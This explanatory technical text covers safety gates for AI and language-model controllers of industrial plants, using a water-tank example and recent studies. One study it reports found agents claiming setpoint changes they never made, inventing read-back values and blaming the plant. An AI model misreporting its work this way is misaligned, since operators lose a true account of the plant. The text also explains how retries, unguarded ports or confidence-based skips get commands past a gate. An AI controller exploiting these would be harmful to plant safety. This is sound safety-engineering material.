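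The worst case for the watchdog is a crash just after the gate has admitted a command for 5 L/s at almost 800 L. The level then reaches at most 837.5 L before the pump stops, so the level trip isn't needed. The timeout would have to be at least 5.5 seconds for a crash to push the level to 850 L.

If the level trip has to act, the tank fills to at most 877.5 L. The trip takes 5.5 seconds, or 18 percent of the 30 seconds before overflow. If the tank and trip setting were a tenth of the size, the same pump would fill the tank from the trip point to the brim in 3 seconds, and the same trip would be too slow to prevent an overflow.

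IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026) notes that IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, require only that the response time not exceed the process safety time. A common rule of thumb is to keep the response time below half the process safety time. Dearden calls this rule "somewhat arbitrary" because it doesn't account for how the equipment ages. Dirt can make valves stick and sensors respond more slowly, so the margin should match the slowing engineers expect before the equipment is next restored to new condition.

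In his exponential model, a part that takes T seconds when new takes T × e^(G × M/100) seconds after M years, where G is the percentage growth per year. The half-time rule corresponds to about 7 percent a year for ten years. He suggests 0.5 percent for electrical parts such as contactors, and 7 percent as a starting point where fouling is likely and no test data exist.

If the tank's trip slowed by 0.5 percent a year, it would go from 5.5 to about 5.8 seconds in ten years. At 7 percent a year, it would take 11.1 seconds, still within the time available, and let in about 55 L. Dearden also subtracts any delay caused by an inaccurate trip setting from the available time. A sensor that reads 10 L low starts the trip 2 seconds late at full flow, which leaves 28 seconds.

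The budget must also cover faults in the safety equipment. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* is the worst-case time from the sensor's action to the safe state "in the presence of errors or failures". Suppose the tank's level sensor sent its signal over a network with its own 3-second watchdog, and the link failed just as the level reached 850 L. The response could then take 8.5 seconds and let in 42.5 L. The tank's hard-wired trip avoids the watchdog delay because a broken wire opens the contactor directly.

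### Controllers that answer too late

A language model may take many seconds to choose a command, and the equipment keeps running in the meantime. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this delay with 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Snake and Tetris. The game kept running with the previous control active while a model generated its answer.

One study used six types of game to compare GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, which picks from a list of options in about half a second. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough to score well, since no model averaged more than 16.62.

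The games ran at their own pace and gave the models text descriptions, so these scores don't predict how well either model would run a pump. But with a pump, too, a delay can make a correct decision arrive too late. Suppose a controller with a 19-second delay reads a level of 760 L while the pump runs at 5 L/s, and correctly decides to stop. The level reaches 850 L after 18 seconds, so the trip acts one second before the stop command arrives. Without the trip, an agent that took two minutes to answer from a level of 700 L would stop the pump a minute after the overflow began.

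*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) points out that many simulators freeze while a model reasons, which makes slow planners look better than they are. Its own method moves the simulation forward by the time the model took. The agent stands still during that time, whereas in Pan and colleagues' games the last control stays on. A pump would stop while the model reasons under the first arrangement and keep pumping under the second. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes the same freezing in conventional training. Freezing works well for tasks such as coding, where little changes while the model reasons.

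As well as shortening the model's reasoning, designers can make the coupling reject commands older than a set limit. Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the wait for an answer, from "action age", the time from the observation until the action takes effect. Action age is the better basis for the limit because it includes any wait after the answer arrives. The limit also blocks old commands that a link delivers all at once after an interruption. It should apply only to commands that start or continue pumping, because a late "stop" command should still be obeyed.

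Making commands expire can interrupt or slow the process when the model takes a long time to answer. The tank's 3-second watchdog would trip during every 19-second answer if only commands reset it. A separate heartbeat would prevent those trips, but the old command would then stay active for the whole 19 seconds. The controller could instead send commands that end by themselves, such as "4 L/s for 5 seconds". Each would add 20 L, so with one command every 19 seconds the tank would fill at an average of about 1 L/s, roughly a quarter of the commanded rate.

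A division of labour avoids most of that loss. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, combined fast reactions with slower planning in three games. The combination consistently did better than either approach alone as the tasks became harder and the time pressure rose. Pan and colleagues used the slow model only between games, when GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. The method needs saved or resettable situations to practise on, so a plant would need a good simulator first.

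For the tank, the language model could set a target such as "fill to 700 L", and a conventional controller could adjust the pump every second, with the 3-second watchdog still in place. The target would need its own expiry time, perhaps ten minutes, because the conventional controller would keep sending its heartbeat even if the language model crashed.

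## Checking each command before it is executed

A command can arrive on time, intact and from a working controller, and still overfill the tank. The command gate has to catch such commands before they are executed. Gates differ mainly in how much information they need. The simplest uses only the command, while the most elaborate simulates the plant several seconds ahead.

### Allowlists, ranges and step limits

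An allowlist names the commands the gate may pass, and the gate blocks everything else. The tank's list might have two entries, "set the flow" and "stop". A range limit keeps the flow between 0 and 5 L/s. A step limit lets the flow change by at most 1 L/s per second, which protects the pipes from pressure surges. These rules take a few lines of code and block a request to run the pump backwards or a mistaken value such as 50 L/s.

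None of them depends on the level, so they all allow 5 L/s into a tank that holds 799 L if the pump is already running at that rate. Adding the rule "no filling above 800 L" would not keep the tank within its limit, because the rule acts too late. If the level is 799 L and the flow is 5 L/s, the fastest slowdown the step limit allows is to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 L/s, which adds another 10 L and brings the level to 809 L.

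### Shields

A shield allows a command only if it is viable, meaning that the system can still be kept safe afterwards. To keep the tank within 800 L, the shield allows "5 L/s" only up to 785 L, because another second at that rate adds 5 L and the slowdown after it adds 10 L. Between 785 and 790 L, a pump at full flow has to start slowing down. Above 790 L, a pump at full flow can't slow down in time, so the shield prevents the tank from reaching that state.

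*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build shields automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The method doesn't require an understanding of the controller's inner workings, which makes it attractive when the controller is a neural network.

If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the shield can work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

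risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of an unsafe outcome that any later behaviour can achieve from there. The sum runs over all possible next states. An action passes if its risk is at or below a threshold, which is 5 percent over 15 steps in the sample program. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so a controller that repeatedly takes a 5 percent risk can build up a much larger total risk.

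The software calculates the risks once, before operation, and stores them. A "pre-shield" then gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, while a "post-shield" lets the controller choose and replaces an unsafe choice. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones. A language model could receive the list in its prompt, but it might still choose an action that isn't on the list, so it would also need a post-shield.

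The stored table can become very large. If the level is measured in steps of 1 L and the flow in steps of 1 L/s, the tank has about 6,000 states. Ten such tanks have more than 10^37 combinations of states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about six continuous variables.

### Control barrier functions

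A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. It is a quantity h that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, h = 800 − volume, which is the room left below the gate's limit. The gate admits a command only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

The number γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, sets the largest share of the remaining room that one step may use up. A smaller γ keeps the system further from the boundary, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains.

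With one-second steps and no outflow, a flow of q L/s gives h(next) = h(now) − q. If γ = 0.1, the condition becomes h − q ≥ 0.9h, or q ≤ 0.1h:

| Level | Room left (h) | Highest flow the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 700 L | 100 L | 10 L/s (the pump can only deliver 5) |
| 750 L | 50 L | 5 L/s |
| 780 L | 20 L | 2 L/s |
| 790 L | 10 L | 1 L/s |
| 799 L | 1 L | 0.1 L/s |
| 800 L | 0 L | 0 L/s |

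If each step leaves at least 90 percent of the remaining room below 800 L, then k steps leave at least 0.9^k of the initial room. That fraction shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the level never passes 800 L. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the general case.

The gate can adjust a command instead of rejecting it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find the command closest to the proposed one that still meets the condition. For the tank, this is the smaller of the proposed flow and 0.1h, so a proposal of 4 L/s at 790 L becomes 1 L/s.

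The condition slows the end of filling, so going from 750 to 790 L takes about 16 seconds instead of 8. It has no effect at the working level of 700 L, though with γ = 0.05 the gate would start to slow the pump at that level.

In return, the gate limits the damage from a crash. The earlier worst case of 837.5 L was for a gate that allows 5 L/s almost up to 800 L. With the barrier condition, even if a crashed controller's last command runs for the full 7.5 seconds that the watchdog and pump need to stop the flow, it fills at most 75 percent of the remaining room, so the level stays below 800 L.

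A condition like this works only if the equipment can always meet it. With γ = 0.1, the highest permitted flow falls by at most 0.5 L/s each second, which is within the step limit. With γ = 0.5, the gate would allow 5 L/s at 790 L but only 2.5 L/s one second later, a drop that exceeds the step limit. For the tank, γ must be no more than 0.2. The formal definition therefore requires every safe state to have at least one command that meets the condition. Finding a function with this property is the hard part, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that no universal method exists.

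The condition also doesn't cover the time between checks. This doesn't matter in the tank, because at a steady flow the level is highest at the end of each step. A robot arm, however, could hit an obstacle and be clear of it again by the next check. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) derives a stricter condition that covers the whole interval by allowing for the most the system could change during it.

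### Forward simulation

A gate can also test a command by simulating it. The simulation starts from the current state, applies the command for one step, and then switches to a simple backup controller. The gate allows the command if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in a state already known to be safe.

For the tank, the backup controller slows the pump by 1 L/s each second, and the safe end state is a stopped pump with the level at or below 800 L. If the controller proposes 5 L/s at 783 L, the simulated level rises to 788, 792, 795, 797 and finally 798 L, so the gate admits the command. At 787 L, the same proposal would raise the level to 802 L, so the gate rejects it.

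The gate gives the same verdicts as the shield's table would, but calculates only the current case. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the safe region, the set of all states from which the system can be kept safe. Reachability analysis calculates this region mathematically in advance, and a barrier function describes it with a formula. A simulating gate has no explicit description of the region and treats a state as safe if it can find a backup run from there.

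Some gates search for a backup plan instead of using a fixed backup controller. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a gate that does this by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Searching can admit more commands, since it may find a plan that works when the fixed controller would fail. It also takes more computing, and the tank's gate has one second before the next command is due.

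### Why repeated tries weaken a gate

Every gate that depends on noisy measurements will sometimes admit an unsafe command. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft of September 2026) examines what happens if the controller tries again after a rejection. Suppose the gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits a share α of the unsafe ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of k unsafe proposals is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α = 5 percent, that chance is 40 percent after 10 unsafe proposals and 92 percent after 50.

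In the paper's example, each command is unsafe because of a different hidden quantity, and the gate has one noisy reading of each quantity. An example would be a plant with 50 valves, each holding back too much pressure and each with its own gauge. A controller that asked to open the valves one after another would probably reach one whose gauge error was large enough for the gate to allow the command. The controller wouldn't need to be hostile, since many AI planners routinely generate several candidates or retry after a rejection.

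The chance that at least one unsafe command passes the check depends on how the errors are related. If ten fill commands all depend on the same level reading, they share its error, and the chance stays at 5 percent. In the worst case, the chance after k tries is k × α, where α is the 5 percent chance for a single try, so it reaches 50 percent after 10 tries and 100 percent after 20. Each new reading also has its own error, so a controller that repeats an unsafe request every second for 50 seconds may get close to 50 independent tries, even with a single gauge.

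Limiting the controller to three tries would reduce the chance to 14 percent, which is still almost three times the error rate the gate was tested for.

### Certifying the whole set at once

Wan and colleagues address this by reversing the order. The gate first calculates the full set of permitted commands from its own measurements, and only then compares the proposal with that set. For the tank, the set could be any flow from 0 to 0.1h, with h based on the highest level consistent with the readings.

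At each decision, the gate can now fail only by including a nonviable command in the set. If the probability of that is 5 percent, it remains 5 percent however many proposals the controller checks against the set. Their first theorem shows that this probability is exactly the worst-case risk of a nonviable proposal getting through. The risk can't be higher, because a nonviable proposal gets through only if the set contains it. It can't be lower, because a controller with access to the true state could pick out a nonviable command whenever the set contained one.

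Keeping the overall error rate for 50 gauges at 5 percent requires a stricter test of each gauge than 5 percent. The simplest method is to divide the allowance equally, so that each gauge has a 0.1 percent chance of a dangerous error. This widens the margins, so the gate permits fewer commands. Wan and colleagues similarly warn that 13 independent 95 percent confidence intervals are all correct only 51 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, each interval must extend 2.89 standard errors instead of 1.96.

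This covers one decision. Over a whole run of T steps, the theorem bounds the probability of a violation, which in the tank means a level above 800 L:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ ε_t + η

- Γ (gamma) is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range that the gate treats as possible.
- ε_t (epsilon) is the probability that the calculation at step t permits a command that would be nonviable somewhere in that range. The sum adds these up over all T steps.
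- η (eta) is the probability that the design itself fails, so that the level passes 800 L even though every executed command was viable or the backup controller took over as intended.

The sum in the middle can grow quickly. At one decision a second, an ε_t of one in a million adds up to 8.6 percent a day. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random element, such as the tank's 0.1h rule. If the calculation is correct, every ε_t is zero, and with Γ and η each at 0.1 percent for the day, the bound falls from 8.8 to 0.2 percent.

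The bound doesn't depend on the controller, so it stays the same even if engineers retrain the controller or replace it halfway through a run. A worse controller gets less work done and makes the backup controller take over more often, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### What the proofs assume

The most important condition is that every command the AI controller proposes goes through the gate. Any command outside the permitted set must cause a switch to the backup controller. The tank's drive may well have its own network port for maintenance. If the AI controller can reach that port, the guarantee is void, because commands sent there skip the gate.

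A bypass can also be part of the gate's own rules. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. This is a bypass because any controller can report high confidence. But letting the controller's suggestions narrow the set of permitted commands is harmless, since this can only remove commands.

The proofs also assume that someone has identified which commands are viable and shown that the backup controller works. Any error in this work counts towards η, and the bound on η must hold for every possible controller, including one that forces a hand-over at every opportunity, which is a demanding requirement. If one hand-over in 100 fails and a poor controller causes one every hour, at least one will fail on about one day in five. The theorem's guarantee is independent of the controller only because the backup has to meet this requirement.

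Γ likewise has to hold whatever the controller does. Engineers can't establish it just by recording normal operation under one controller, because another controller may take the plant into states that the first never reached. The proofs cover only a single gate on a single path, so a plant with separate gates for several machines would need a new analysis.

The paper contains no experiments. Its main proofs are short enough to check by hand, so the main uncertainty is whether a given plant can meet their assumptions.

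### When the gate cannot see the full state

Wan and colleagues' second theorem limits what any gate can achieve with incomplete information. Take two states that the gate may confuse, and a command that is viable in the first but not in the second. In the tank, 2 L/s is allowed at 780 L and forbidden at 800 L. The theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

- ᾱ (alpha-bar) is the probability that, in the second state, the permitted set contains a nonviable command.
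- β (beta) is the probability that, in the first state, the gate withholds the viable command.
- δ (delta) measures how well the gate's information separates the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of readings. It is 0 if the readings look the same in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

In the second state, the gate permits the command with probability at most ᾱ. The readings in the first state differ from those in the second by at most δ, so the gate permits the command in the first state with probability at most ᾱ + δ. The actual probability in the first state is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ.

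If δ is 0, a gate that permits the unsafe command at most 1 percent of the time must block the safe one at least 99 percent of the time. δ was 0 in Taukoor and colleagues' test, where the command had the same text whether the tank was half full or nearly full. The theorem extends their argument from missing measurements to noisy ones.

Suppose the tank's gauge has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 L. For levels of 780 and 800 L, δ is then about 0.68. If ᾱ is 1 percent, β must be at least 31 percent by the theorem, but even the best possible rule for a single reading withholds the safe command about 63 percent of the time. Averaging four independent readings at a constant level reduces this to about 5 percent.

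More readings don't help if the sensors can't detect the difference. For example, reading a valve's limit switch a thousand times is no better than reading it once for detecting a broken stem.

The plant can keep running when its state is uncertain. Engineers can change the design so that the dangerous state can't occur, for example by adding an overflow pipe at 790 L. The gate can also permit only commands that are viable in every state consistent with the readings, and hand over to the backup controller if no command qualifies. If the level could be anywhere between 780 and 790 L, the gate still allows 1 L/s.

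Better sensors give the controller more freedom. A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), recommends spending a limited sensor budget on measuring whatever currently restricts the permitted commands. For a tank close to 800 L, that would favour a second level gauge over a better flow meter.

### The objection that gates are too cautious

A gate that rejects too much slows the plant down and tempts operators to bypass it. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write that if a shield steps in only at the last moment, the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck and never finish its task. A tank gate that admitted full flow right up to 800 L would switch the pump on and off repeatedly, as a self-resetting trip does. The barrier condition avoids this by reducing the flow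 gradually.

Jin and colleagues' own solution looks several steps ahead. If the controller's plan would become unsafe within those steps, it simulates the controller and the shield together and picks the safe action with the best expected result. In simulated grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path.

Oh and colleagues answer the objection with a proof. They define a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest region in which it can be kept safe. The best controller behind such a filter performs as well in the long run as the best controller that never breaks the limits, because the filter removes only actions that no safe controller could use. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the system starts in the safe region and that the environment's rules don't change.

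Perfect filters are rare outside small systems, so the researchers also tested approximate ones on a simulated car with two tasks. A filter that simulated each action before it was executed had no safety violations in five training runs per task. One that used a learned estimate of safety had some, though fewer than the methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the other methods. The simulating filter had the advantage that a stopped car is known to be safe, which is not true of many other machines.

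Rejecting safe states may also do less harm than it seems. Wang, Cohen and colleagues tested several filters on a simulated car on a racetrack. A learned barrier function wrongly classed 37 percent of safe states as unsafe. Yet with this filter the car had no collisions in its test runs and passed an average of 90 markers along the track, compared with 80 for the filter based on the exact safe region. The researchers used one track and one basic controller, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But caution does little harm in states the system doesn't need to visit, such as levels above 750 L in a tank that works at 700 L.

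Classing unsafe states as safe was a more serious error than the reverse. A hand-derived barrier function that accounted for the track's edge but not for the limits on speed and turning rate made this error at a rate of 26 percent, and only 68 of 100 runs finished without a collision.

### The objection that the model may be wrong

A gate's guarantee is only as reliable as its model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* acknowledges this dependence and argues that it is unavoidable. If a command's safety depends on the plant's state, the gate needs some description of which actions are unsafe in which states. Without one, it can enforce only fixed limits such as allowlists and ranges.

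The effect of an error depends on whether it is in the pump or the level sensor. If the tank's pump delivers twice the commanded flow, each step uses up to 20 percent of the remaining room instead of 10, but the level still doesn't pass 800 L because the gate uses the next reading to correct its calculation. In this simple model, the pump could deliver up to ten times the commanded flow before one step overshot the limit. If the level sensor reads 10 L low, however, the gate keeps admitting flow until the reading is 800 L, so the true level can reach 810 L, and no later reading from that sensor reveals the error.

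A gate that plans ahead can also fail when the system deviates even slightly from its model, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. If the tank reaches 803 L, for example, every backup plan starts above the limit, so the gate finds no valid plan. They add a second calculation that always has a solution because it treats the limits as soft. It looks for a way back to the region where the original gate works. For the tank, this would mean keeping the pump off until the level falls.

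Designers can also build the uncertainty into the model. Pranger and Könighofer's software can replace random events with an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. The guarantee then holds whatever the environment does within the model, but more commands are rejected. It still doesn't cover events that the model leaves out, such as someone connecting a second pipe to the tank.

Some hazards are too complicated to write down as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a model on a robot's camera images and used it to filter commands that would, for example, spill an open bag of sweets. The filter reduced failures by 64 percent compared with an unfiltered controller trained by imitation. They point out that even a perfectly calculated filter would assure safety only with respect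 to its training data.

Searching for good actions makes errors in a learned model more dangerous. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. As with retries, the more candidates a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model wrongly rates as safe. Certifying the whole set doesn't remove such errors, because if the model is wrong about which commands are viable, the permitted set is wrong too, and the error counts towards η.

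## Tests of language-model controllers behind command checks

Three studies from 2026 measured how a plant behaves when a language model proposes commands and a gate checks them. Two of the plants are simulated and one is real. In all three studies, the model works one level above the plant's conventional controllers and mainly sets their targets, such as temperature or purity. In one study, it can also start standby pumps and request emergency cooling.

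### A gate that contains a drifting target

In the preprint *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026), an independent researcher, put the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in charge of a simulated distillation column. The column separates a mixture into a top product, which should contain 99 percent of the lighter component, and a bottom product, which should contain 1 percent. Every five minutes, the model proposes a target for each product.

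Before a proposal takes effect, the gate copies the column's state and simulates the next 30 minutes. If the simulation violates any of nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator ranges, the gate blocks the proposal and substitutes the last target it accepted. If it hasn't accepted one yet, the run ends.

The experiment compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Source of the targets | Controller that holds the column at them |
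|---|---|---|
| Simple control | Operator, fixed | Feedback loops tuned for one operating point |
| Predictive control | Operator, fixed | A controller that plans ahead with a linear model |
| Ungated agent | Language model | The same predictive controller |
| Gated agent | Language model, behind the gate | The same predictive controller |

Rosenthal's error measure multiplies how far the products are from their targets by how long they stay off target. A product that is one percentage point off for ten minutes adds 0.1 to the error.

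The language model was bad at holding the column steady after a disturbance. Its 95th-percentile error across 16 operating points was 3.90, compared with 0.38 for predictive control alone. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, had about twice the error of predictive control. When Rosenthal removed the predictive controller and put DeepSeek above the simple feedback loops, the column did worse after every disturbance than it did when those loops had fixed targets.

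The ranking reversed when the column had to reach its targets from an unfavourable start. The ungated agent's 95th-percentile error was then 58.55, compared with 162.08 for predictive control. The agent's advantage is less certain than its weakness, because about 416 of DeepSeek's 800 runs on that task collapsed and the comparison included no controller with a nonlinear model.

Part of the trouble with disturbances came from the prompt, which instructed the model to minimise the error without specifying the target from which to measure it. In some runs, the model took the disturbed column's current purity as its new target. The products then drifted further, and the model changed the target again. At one operating point, this happened in six of ten runs after the feed rate rose by 20 percent. In one ungated run, the lighter component's share of the bottom product moved toward 69 percent instead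 of 1 percent.

At that operating point, the gate cut the worst-case error from 11.46 to 0.774 and the median from 6.40 to 0.49, but it didn't bring the column back. Each early shift of the target passed the check because the column stayed within its limits for the next 30 minutes, and the danger came from later shifts. By the time the gate began to block shifts, the last accepted target had drifted too. The tank's gate has the same weakness. If a controller kept raising its target from 700 L in 5 L steps, the gate would accept every step until the level neared 800 L and then hold it there, almost 100 L too high.

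Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs and reduced the median error to 0.126, well below the median error with the gate. Rosenthal tested this fix only on DeepSeek. Someone also had to find the ambiguity before fixing it, whereas the gate limited the damage without anyone needing to know about the ambiguity.

### When the target sits on the limit

Most of the gate's interventions were unrelated to this drift. In 200 gated runs, it checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. One constraint, a 99 percent upper limit on the purity of the top product, caused 534 of those blocks. The target purity was also 99 percent. After several of the disturbances, the predictive controller settled 0.004 to 0.06 percentage points above the target, so the simulated run exceeded the limit even when the proposal was correct. The tank would have the same problem if its working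 level were 800 L.

Rosenthal also reports that the gate corrected 318 harmful proposals. This is a second count of the same 590 blocks, by effect instead of cause:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a proposal that departed from the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because no accepted target existed | 51 |

The two counts overlap heavily. Only 56 blocks came from constraints other than the purity limit, and one of those ended a run, so at least 263 of the 318 corrections came from the purity limit.

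The 318 are therefore weak evidence that the gate can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, and in one of the three, every blocked proposal was the specification itself. In these scenarios, the column ran on its fixed target from the second decision on, and all ten runs of a scenario gave identical errors. After a drop in feed, the median error was 0.061 with the gate, compared with 0.198 without it, because the language model no longer had any influence.

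At an operating point where the ungated model had never drifted, the overlap between target and limit also made the specification itself fail the check at the first decision. There was no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended immediately.

Rosenthal proposes fixing this by setting the target slightly inside the limit, but he has not tested it. If the controller's offset stayed the same, a target of 98.9 percent would leave enough room. A designer could find such conflicts between target and limit before adding any AI by running the plant on its ordinary targets and counting how often the gate rejects a command.

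### Five ways to check a recovery action

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language models during faults in a simulated plant. The plant turns isopropyl alcohol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight conventional control loops, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 interlocks that the models cannot change or bypass. Six of the interlocks stop the plant.

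The 20 scenarios include failed pumps, a leak, a biased pressure sensor and lost cooling, with up to three faults at once. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. An agent can change the targets of the control loops, reduce the feed, start a standby pump or request measures such as emergency cooling. It can make at most four proposals per decision.

Every proposal first passes a basic check for unknown commands and out-of-range values. The researchers then compared five arrangements:

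- **No further check.** The plant carries out the first proposal that passes the basic check.
- **Language-model judge.** A second call to the same model reviews the proposal against written criteria, with the plant's current state in the prompt.
- **Digital twin.** A copy of the simulated plant runs 30 minutes ahead, and the software compares the result with doing nothing.
- **Rules.** Deterministic checks establish whether the proposal cites genuine evidence, names the hazard and follows the plant's procedures and limits of authority.
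- **Rules and simulation.** A proposal that satisfies the rules must also pass a 30-minute simulation.

The rules come from a framework that *ADMITBench* (2026) describes as a way to evaluate industrial AI advice, and explicitly not as a way to approve deployment.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the "repeated" column, the agent could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, it normally decided once per fault and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

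| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

With one decision per fault, agents based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral had between 5 and 8 stops with a check and 7 without one, compared with 18 stops when there was no agent. Most of the reduction therefore came from having an agent that could, for example, start a standby pump, and the checks added little.

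Checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could keep acting. There were then nine plant stops without checks and five with either the rules or the digital twin. Repeated action gives an agent more chances to upset a plant that is already recovering. For instance, when the hydrogen vent lost capacity, the unchecked agent repeatedly cut the feed, and the plant stopped after the original fault had gone. The two protocols also differed in how faults were diagnosed and rejections were reported, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of acting more often.

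Llama 3.2, the smallest model, had 13 stops without a check and 7 with the rules. Much of the benefit may have come from the model proposing better commands rather than from the rules blocking bad ones. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. These four cases probably account for most of the improvement. The rules require the model to fill in a structured record with evidence and procedural steps, and Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that this record, with the feedback on rejected attempts, guided the model towards a usable command.

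Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are small by current standards.

In four scenarios, all with lost condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. They did not search combinations of actions. A check can reject a bad proposal, but if no good one exists, the plant still needs an interlock that stops it safely.

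### One checked path on real equipment

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change targets on a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band 3 °C wide. In six others, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. The model was GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, in most of the runs and gpt-5.6-sol in the rest.

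Every command from the agent goes through one piece of software, which is the same in every run. It checks, in order:

1. whether the run allows changes to that setpoint
2. whether the value is within the permitted range
3. whether a person has recently written to the plant
4. whether the change respects limits on its size, on the total change and on the time since the last one.

If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and records the result. It records refused commands too.

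The software received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents had to discover the permitted setpoint and its limits from these refusals, so the 41 percent refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the software would refuse an agent with proper instructions. The study had no runs without the checks, so nobody knows how many of the 25 commands would have caused trouble. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature.

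The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, and all setpoint changes during the runs went through the checked path. In at least four runs, however, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent reported five changes over a period of 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it issued no commands. For four of those changes, it also gave values that it claimed to have read back from the plant. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it said the plant was at fault.

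An operator who read only the agent's account would have believed that someone was adjusting the temperature. Joo and Kim therefore treat the software's log as the record of what happened. For the same reason, any check that depends on earlier commands, such as a limit on total change, has to take those commands from its own log and not from the agent.

The checked path carries only the agent's commands. Operators can still change setpoints through the plant's supervisory software, and one of the plant's past incidents was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent on a real coating machine whose design avoids part of this problem. The machine's interlocks apply to commands from both the agent and the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops a person's command stops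 the same command from the agent. The researchers have not tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts to break it.

Such safeguards are still rare in building control. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models for heating and ventilation, found no prototype with limit-enforcing software, a built-in fallback controller or an independent watchdog. Joo and Kim's plant does have limit-enforcing software.

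### Rules, simulations and language-model judges

An advantage of fixed rules is that they judge a command the same way whichever model proposed it. *APEXA* (2026) applies such rules at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, where five checks on position, speed and similar limits run before any motor command. The researchers tested these checks with four models from three companies and describe the result as a property of the code, not a statistical estimate.

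However, rules block only what someone has written them to block. In a separate test of the rules in *OperAItor*, a program submitted a deliberately inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the rules blocked 12. The blocked proposals tried to bypass a protective function, requested drastic measures without evidence, or omitted procedural steps. A proposal can also satisfy every rule and still harm the plant, because the rules do not predict its effect.

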